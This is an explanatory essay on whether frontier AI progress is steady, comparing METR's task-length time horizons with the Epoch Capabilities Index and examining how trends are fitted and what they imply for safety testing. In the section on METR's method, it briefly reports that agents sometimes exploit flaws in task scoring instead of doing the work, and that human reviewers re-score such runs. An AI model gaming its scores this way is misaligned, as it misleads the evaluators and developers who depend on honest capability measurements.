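# The pace of frontier AI progress: can a steady rate of new abilities be expected to continue?

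## The claim, and four things "steady" can mean

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies release new ones every few months, and recent generations have done work that their predecessors could not. Many people expect this to continue at about the rate of recent years, with next year's best models improving on today's by roughly as much as today's improved on last year's, and continuing to take on new kinds of task. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Lockwood excerpts, that behind the swings of public opinion there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities".

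Developers rely on some such expectation when they plan safety tests. Several have published safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these name dangerous capabilities in advance and set out how and when the company will test for them. If progress speeds up and the testing interval stays the same, more untested ability builds up between tests. Reports also go out of date sooner. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described the position on 15 July, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarked that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seemed long.

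Governments face a wider mismatch, because Congress can take several years to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses this mismatch to argue for new rules, including compulsory outside testing of models above a threshold of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). The argument includes a conditional forecast that extremely powerful systems are likely if the past relation between computing power and ability holds for another year or two. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a policy research organisation, warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s.

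Much of the forecasting is based on one chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It plots the length of tasks that models can complete against the models' release dates. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that the chart is a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the test behind the chart the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

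Some developers now want to set the pace of progress as well as predict it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on a measured score and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's own figures and a list of drawbacks. If companies adopt such limits, the future rate will depend partly on their choices, which cannot be extrapolated from past trends.

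### How developers make and test the models

A frontier language model is trained in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Developers track this stage by the model's "loss", which, as Kaplan explains, measures how well the raw model compresses the information in text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. In this stage it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, as with much code and mathematics.

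In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that over the same few months developers also used more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. So if a trend breaks at that date, the timing alone doesn't show which of these changes caused it.

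Pre-training and later training need not advance together. OpenAI's published loss figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. Pre-training improved again from GPT-5.3 onward. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this pattern is an artefact of measurement; Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it is possible. If the pattern is real, overall progress can look steady even when its source changes.

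A trained model on its own only produces text. To give it longer tasks, developers and testers turn it into an agent by adding software that gives it tools, such as a command line. The software runs the model in a loop, so that it can act, see the result and act again.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and Stanford HAI (2026) reports that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. By November METR had added much longer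 tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

### Four readings of "steady"

People who say that progress is steady may mean any of four things.

**"Steady" can mean that models gain the same number of new task types each period.** A task type is a kind of work, such as repairing a software fault or designing an experiment, and it counts as gained when models do it at a stated level of reliability. This reading is the closest to the everyday claim and the hardest to measure. The count depends on the reliability required and on how finely one divides up work, since "programming" can be one type or fifty. In an example from METR, an agent built on GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded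 on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. One could defend either counting "two-hour software work" as a task type that GPT-5 had gained or leaving it out.

Scores can also rise without new types of ability appearing. In METR's November 2026 tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same tests showed some abilities still growing exponentially.

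**"Steady" can mean gaining the same number of index points each year.** The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Progress is steady in this sense when the best score rises along a straight line. Epoch AI has found that it has done so since the first reasoning models, at 14 points a year. The line for non-reasoning models is also straight, at 6 points a year. Progress therefore looks constant within the period since September 2024, but looks like it jumped to more than double the speed when the two lines are compared.

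A straight line on an index of AI ability shows equal gains only if every point on the index is worth the same. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts such an index with temperature: one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter, but nobody has shown that the step from 130 to 131 on an index of AI ability is as large an improvement as the step from 160 to 161. For the same reason, Anthropic's statement in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems are becoming "exponentially more powerful" has a definite meaning only once somebody says what is being counted, as does the claim that AI is "hitting a wall".

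**The same doubling time for task length.** METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR predicts a model will complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work rather than how long the agent runs, which is usually much less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have picked up since 2024. Steady progress here means that each doubling takes as long as the one before.

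Steady doubling is far from steady progress in hours. Suppose the best model has a horizon of two hours, which could either double every six months or grow by two hours every six months.

| Months from now | Horizon if it doubles every six months | Hours gained in the last six months | Horizon if it grows by two hours every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | – | 2 hours |
| 6 | 4 hours | 2 | 4 hours |
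| 12 | 8 hours | 4 | 6 hours |
| 18 | 16 hours | 8 | 8 hours |
| 24 | 32 hours | 16 | 10 hours |

The two futures are the same for the first six months, but after two years their horizons differ by a factor of three. If the horizon keeps doubling, the last six months add 16 hours, as much as all the earlier progress combined. Progress measured in hours is then accelerating, but measured in doublings it is steady, with four evenly spaced over two years. If the horizon instead grows by two hours every six months, progress is steady in hours but slowing in doublings, because the first doubling takes six months and the next takes a year.

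This is also why one chart of AI progress can show a gentle slope and another a steep curve, and why progress across the same models can be called either linear or exponential. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before it fits a trend, so each doubling becomes an equal step and the steep curve becomes nearly a straight line.

**The same interval between notable releases.** This is how people see progress in the news. Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos followed two months later. "It feels like an acceleration," Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, then checked whether it was one. But release dates are a poor guide to the size of each improvement. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models set a new record on the ECI at release, at intervals of 16 to 104 days. Three intervals in a row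 were nearly equal, at 55, 58 and 61 days. The corresponding gains were 0.5, 2.5 and 0.3 points, although the uncertainty in each score is larger than the two small gains.

Whether progress looks steady also depends on what one counts as notable. Claude Fable 5 set the last of those thirteen records on 9 June 2026, and it still stood when Epoch AI took its data on 1 September. Developers released twenty more models in those twelve weeks, but none set a new record.

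Splitting the same gain into more frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI fills in values between releases as a check. A short interval can also come with an unusually big step. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos Preview gained about 8 points on Anthropic's own version of the index in the two months after Opus 4.6, while a gain of that size had earlier taken about six months. Companies also choose what to release, so the public record of releases can leave out models that already exist. Mowshowitz writes that the August risk report covered an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

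### Three questions that get merged

Whichever reading one picks, "is progress steady?" contains three questions: what the rate has been, whether it has changed, and whether it will last.

The past rate depends on the starting date. With METR's original set of tasks, the doubling time is 196 days over the whole record and 165 days counting only from 2023, according to METR (2026). Both figures are valid, but a forecaster who quotes one without its starting date has made an unstated judgement about which years resemble the future.

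Testing whether the rate has changed means comparing periods, which requires several models on each side of the suspected break. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined, coinciding with the arrival of reasoning models. The evidence for a further break in spring 2026 was much weaker when Todd reviewed it, because it rested mainly on Mythos, and one model hardly changes a trend. Todd also raised the possibility that Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount for that model, in which case the extra progress would otherwise have come in later years.

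Whether the rate will last is a separate question, because a speed-up can be real and still be temporary. The shape of the curve so far cannot answer it, because growth that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early part. For this reason, METR does not fit a levelling-off curve to its horizons. It has seen no sign of slowing, and with only the early part to go on, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. Whether the rate will last depends on what has been producing it and whether those causes can continue.

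People who have studied the evidence give five main answers. Amodei thinks ability has risen smoothly with computing power and will probably continue to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the view that progress is getting faster. According to the summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic was developing its models about twice as quickly as a year before. 80,000 Hours sets out the argument that progress will slow, which is that developers could greatly increase how long models think only once, and there are not enough chips to do it again. Lewis holds that nobody can say whether progress is steady, because no scale of AI ability has equal units. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend does not carry over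 to real work, where data from inside OpenAI and Google show that models reliably complete only far shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply.

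## Choosing what to measure: task length or a combined benchmark score

Which of these answers looks right depends partly on how one measures progress. A measure that covers several years has to work for both the weakest and the strongest models, but any single benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a much easier test of common sense, so it can't show which is better.

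Benchmark scores can go from low to high quickly. In January 2025 Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard test across many academic subjects, on which the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The two scores aren't fully comparable because of the tools, but the gain is about three percentage points a month over 22 months. At that rate the score would pass 100% within another nine months, so the curve has to flatten soon, however fast the models improve.

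The low starting score was also partly by design. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that the exam's makers filtered out questions the best language models of the time could answer.

Two measures avoid this problem. METR rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, which puts a three-second task and an eight-hour task on one scale. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models tested on it, then combines the benchmarks into an index. The two methods use almost the same equation and differ mainly in where the difficulty ratings come from.

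### METR's time horizon, step by step

METR starts by paying professionals to do the tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. For the first version of the test, they made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates.

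The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR (2026) explains that it left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Counting them would increase the task lengths, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that this would raise the models' horizons by 28–47%.

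The people doing the tasks are new to them, so METR advises reading "two hours" as the time a new hire or freelancer would need, not someone who already knew the project and would be faster. A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one fault reveals the next.

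METR then runs the agent on each task six times, down from eight in the original study. It limits how long the agent can work and how much text it can process. Every run counts as a success or a failure, so for tasks with a graded score METR sets a pass mark at about human level. For RE-Bench, a group of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each, the pass mark is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, so human reviewers check suspicious runs and re-score them where necessary. Measuring one model usually takes at least a week or two.

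Longer tasks have lower success rates. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the probability that the agent succeeds, and t is the time the task takes a human. The fitting procedure finds h and b separately for each model. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of b sets how sharply P falls with each doubling of task length.

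If a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a b of 0.7, a one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon. The exponent is then −0.7 × 2 = −1.4, and P is 1 / (1 + 0.247), or about 80%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so P is about 20%.

| Task length | Distance from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 doublings shorter | 94% |
| 1 hour | 2 doublings shorter | 80% |
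| 4 hours | none | 50% |
| 16 hours | 2 doublings longer | 20% |
| 64 hours | 4 doublings longer | 6% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. For this model it is about one hour, a quarter of the 50% horizon. In METR's original data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b between about 0.54 and 0.69.

The example model's 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result substantially.

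Near-copies of one task could also distort the fit, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that nine similar tasks count as much as three unrelated ones. The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the model by the same amount. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

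METR puts an interval around each horizon by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of runs. The 95% interval leaves out the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results. Much of this uncertainty is common to all the models, because tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI, and an easy selection of tasks would raise every model's horizon. METR is therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

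### The task suites and the latest horizons

The original suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks from three sources:

- 66 single steps of software work, which take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model has to pick out which of four files is a shell script. METR needed these to measure models from before 2023.
- 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST, which range from one minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the agent has to infer from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program to do it.
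- The seven eight-hour research problems in RE-Bench.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its task suite, with 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mainly because some tasks had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on or were scored incorrectly. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

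Models' estimated horizons changed when the tasks did. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the original GPT-4's fell by 35%. Most of the new estimates were still within the old intervals, which were wide.

The table shows horizons measured with version 1.1. The first five rows are the values METR published in January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting, so the later rows aren't perfectly comparable with the first five. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

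| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

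The upper end of the interval is a little over twice the estimate for GPT-5 and more than five times the estimate for Opus 4.6. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model completes and many that it fails. By early 2026 the best models could do nearly everything in the suite, so a few very long tasks largely determined where the curve crossed 50%. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the lengths of those tasks are more often guesses, and she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. For Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower limit of 16 hours, the suite's ceiling.

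So the time horizon saturates too, and the remedy is to add longer tasks. Because every task is measured by how long it takes people, researchers can add new ones without starting a new data series. Besides the much longer tasks, the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. In one, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

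Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That would be roughly 40 hours, but this is a journalist's summary and should carry less weight than the estimates in the table.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* rates AI models with item response theory, a method from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare students who sat different exams. The method estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. When it is applied to AI, a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Each of these estimates depends on the other, so a computer solves for them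 all at once by searching for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the scores.

The equation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, a, sets how quickly the expected score changes as C moves away from D. In METR's equation, the logarithms of h and t take the places of C and D. METR measures t by timing people, while Epoch AI infers D from the models' scores. METR also fits a slope for each model, whereas Epoch AI fits one for each benchmark.

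Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models in that range, but it also saturates sooner. The equation gives a score of 97% on ARC-AGI at an ECI of 162 and almost 99% at 166, so a four-point difference in ECI that would be obvious around 145 barely changes the score there.

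The equation also makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. Imagine an easy benchmark and a hard one, each with a slope of 0.1:

1. An old model scores 27% on the easy benchmark. By the equation, it is 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty.
2. A later model scores 73% on the easy benchmark, so it is 10 points above the difficulty and 20 points above the old model.
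3. The later model also takes the hard benchmark and scores 27%. The hard benchmark's difficulty is therefore 10 points above this model.
4. A new model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it 20 points above the later model.

The new model is 40 points ahead of the old one, although they have no test in common. If the new model were run on the easy benchmark, its expected score would be about 95%.

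With real data the slopes are also unknown, and many models link each pair of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, and the method fills in the rest. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so if the results show capability rising steadily over time, that trend wasn't built into the equation.

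The scores don't determine where zero is or how big a point is. Adding 100 to every C and every D, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would leave the predicted scores the same. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, an ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. Familiar models can serve as reference points. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between them.

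Epoch AI reports each score with a 90% interval. It estimates the noise in each benchmark's results separately, and assumes less noise when the expected score is near 0% or 100%. If a benchmark's scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, it assumes they vary by 6 points around an expected 90%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI has fixed their positions, and every other interval describes a position relative to those two.

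Scores near the top or bottom of a benchmark are of little use for estimating a model's ability. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts the benchmarks on a common range. The index therefore needs a supply of harder benchmarks, just as METR needs longer tasks. Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates it, because few models have yet done well on them.

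Besides its overall index, Epoch AI calculates separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports scores in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | Overall ECI | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – | – |

By November 2026, the two leaders' newer versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

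### What each measure is good for

The time horizon is the better measure of how much work an agent can handle before it becomes unreliable. People outside AI research can understand its unit, so a company or a regulator can set a threshold such as a day or a week of skilled work. It also allows comparisons across very different models. The newsletter Understanding AI calculates that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, meaning tasks that take a human programmer about three hours instead of two seconds.

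METR's task-length figures cover a narrow range of work, mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any job for a day.

Task-length data also covers only some models, because each measurement takes a lot of effort. METR has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time-horizon estimate, and it warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

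The ECI is better for comparing many models and for noticing changes in the pace of improvement. It mostly reuses existing scores, and the simpler version by Ho and colleagues takes a few seconds to calculate. It covers mathematics, science and other subjects as well as programming. But a score of 166 doesn't directly show what a model can do, and a single number can hide large differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra is ahead overall but three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, so a company choosing a programming agent would do better to use the software score. Ho and colleagues saw a similar split in older models. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

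A single benchmark is still useful for following one subject over a year or two, but it's a weaker guide to anything broader. Ho and colleagues checked how well different scores predicted METR's horizons, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. For their combined score it was 0.85, on models they had left out of the fit. One benchmark, FrontierMath, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both results, and a close fit is much easier to get with so few.

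That link allows a rough conversion between the two measures. The formula from Ho and colleagues gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. METR's own estimates in January 2026 were 3.5 minutes and 3.6 hours. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. GPT-6 Astra is 16 points above GPT-5, or a little over three doublings, which would give it a horizon of about 33 hours. That is fairly close to the working week in Faisal's report, but the conversion rate comes from much weaker models and may no longer hold.

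## Fitting a trend and testing whether its slope has changed

A rate such as "one doubling every four months" comes from a line fitted to data on many models. Careful analysts have fitted that line differently, and their estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizon alone range from three to seven months.

### Choosing the models, the starting date and the scale

Epoch AI and METR usually fit their lines only to record-setters, models that scored higher at release than every earlier model. Otherwise the many small, cheap models that companies release would pull the line down. The drawback is that measurement error affects which models count as record-setters. In Epoch AI's data through December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored two points below Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out three weeks earlier. By 1 September 2026, Epoch AI had re-estimated both scores, and GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. One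 alternative is to include every main numbered release from the leading companies, whether or not it set a record.

The starting date matters because a long record can mix periods with different rates of progress, while a short one leaves few models to fit a trend to. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

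Rates between individual models vary even more. By METR's version 1.1 estimates, the horizon doubled every 89 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, every 188 days between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and every 62 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anyone who relied on the middle interval would have concluded that progress had slowed, ten weeks before Opus 4.6 came out.

The scale used to fit a trend determines which errors count most. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, while some of its critics fit the horizon in minutes. Suppose a curve is 10% too high for a model with a horizon of 173 minutes, and double the measured value for a model with a horizon of 5 minutes. In minutes, the squared errors are about 300 and 25, so the fit depends mainly on the newer, stronger model. In logarithms, the squared error for the weaker model is about 50 times that for the stronger one.

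A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass close to every known point and still forecast badly. A fairer way to compare curves is to fit each one to the early models only and see how well it predicts the later ones.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI ran this test in its April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, on four measures:

- the ECI, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that takes the record back to March 2022
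- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, using much the same method as for the ECI
- a similar index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems.

It fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | What it assumes about the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
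| Straight line with at most one bend | Constant, or changes once at a date the fitting procedure picks |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises, at a pace set by the exponent |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Rises without limit and becomes infinite at a finite date |

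When the logarithm of the time horizon is plotted against time, a straight line means the doubling time is constant, and an exponentially rising curve means it keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI scored the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted all eight curves to the earliest four or five models and measured each curve's error on the later models, then added the next model and repeated the process. The first window closed in January 2024 for the time horizon and in June 2024 for the ECI. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each window closed. Epoch AI fixed this six-month period beforehand, as a compromise between forecasting a useful distance ahead and having enough data to check the forecast.

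It ran every analysis on four versions of the data: models that set a record, main numbered releases, the best score available on each day, and daily values interpolated between records. It also left out one model at a time, or blocks of days in the daily versions, to see whether the same curve still came out best.

The two separate lines did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. The main conclusions held for all four versions of the data. But several of the steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

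The winning curve also benefited from hindsight, which cross-validation does not correct for. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had mattered and split the data accordingly. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have known to fit a second line. The result is therefore good evidence that the rate changed, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the change.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best, with no sign of a speed-up. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. Still, the speed-up may be smaller in other kinds of work, because Epoch AI describes the three measures that did speed up as concentrated in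 programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers.

Epoch AI later fitted the two lines to newer ECI data, using 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 earlier record-setters. The rates of 14 and 6 points a year come from this fit. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. This initial jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate.

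By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old line would have been. About a quarter of that gap came from the initial jump, and the rest came from the steeper slope.

Allowing for a jump also changes the date of the break. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI dated a 90% speed-up in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and a 40% speed-up in METR's horizon to October 2024. The April date could arise even if nothing happened that month. The two later lines, if extended, cross in early February 2024. A bent line that cannot jump has to turn upwards early to reach the higher scores, so the fitted change can come months before the models that caused it.

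By 13 August 2026 the line had reached 164.5, two points above the record that Claude Fable 5 had held since June. The shortfall was not significant, because the 90% prediction interval for a new record-setting model on that date ran from 161.2 to 169.9. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166. The line reaches that level in late September, and the score is within the interval for any release date that autumn. The straight line is therefore consistent with the score of a model that Epoch AI did not use to fit it.

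### METR's doubling time, from seven months to 3.6

The doubling time of METR's time horizon falls as the starting date of the fit moves later. It also fell when METR changed its tasks in January 2026. The table gives both sets of results from *Time Horizon 1.1*, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models included | Original tasks | Version 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
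| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely changes, partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used their old estimates in both columns. In the second row, the new tasks shorten the doubling time by a fifth. They lowered the estimates for early models such as GPT-4 and raised those for recent ones such as GPT-5, which makes the trend line steeper. METR regards the new tasks as an improvement, though it thinks they probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Part of the apparent gain in speed therefore comes from the change of tasks.

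METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is longer than the 89 days in the table, but the tasks changed again, so the difference is poor evidence of a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. The new doubling time is still only about half the earlier figure of seven months.

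Other changes to the method matter less than the choice of tasks. ErnestScribbler reworked the human completion times to account for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor does not change the slope. Nguyen and Fithian propose a different way of estimating the horizons but do not dispute the exponential growth.

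The ECI rises 14 points a year, and five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. That makes 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which matches METR's 131 days. This is only a partial check, because Epoch AI worked out the conversion from models that had both an ECI score and a measured horizon.

A forecast made in advance is a harder test, and the older trend did badly on one. In early 2026 Cotra noted that the 2019–2025 rate implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. But Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February, and Mythos Preview was at 16 or more by May. Cotra revised the doubling time to roughly 3.5 months, according to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*. Even the faster trend of one doubling every 131 days gives only about eight hours for Opus 4.6 when extended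 from Opus 4.5. Eight hours is within METR's wide interval for the model, which starts at 5.3 hours, so the faster trend did better than the older one.

These differences quickly become large. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and assumes a 40-hour working week.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | In working weeks | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 hours | 1.3 | 172 hours |
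| 4.3 months | 111 hours | 2.8 | 766 hours |
| 3.6 months | 161 hours | 4 | 1,625 hours |

After one year, the horizon at the fastest rate is three times as long as at the slowest, and after two years it is more than nine times as long. If a company tested only for dangerous projects that take a person up to two weeks, its margin would last through the first year at the slowest rate but run out during that year at the other two.

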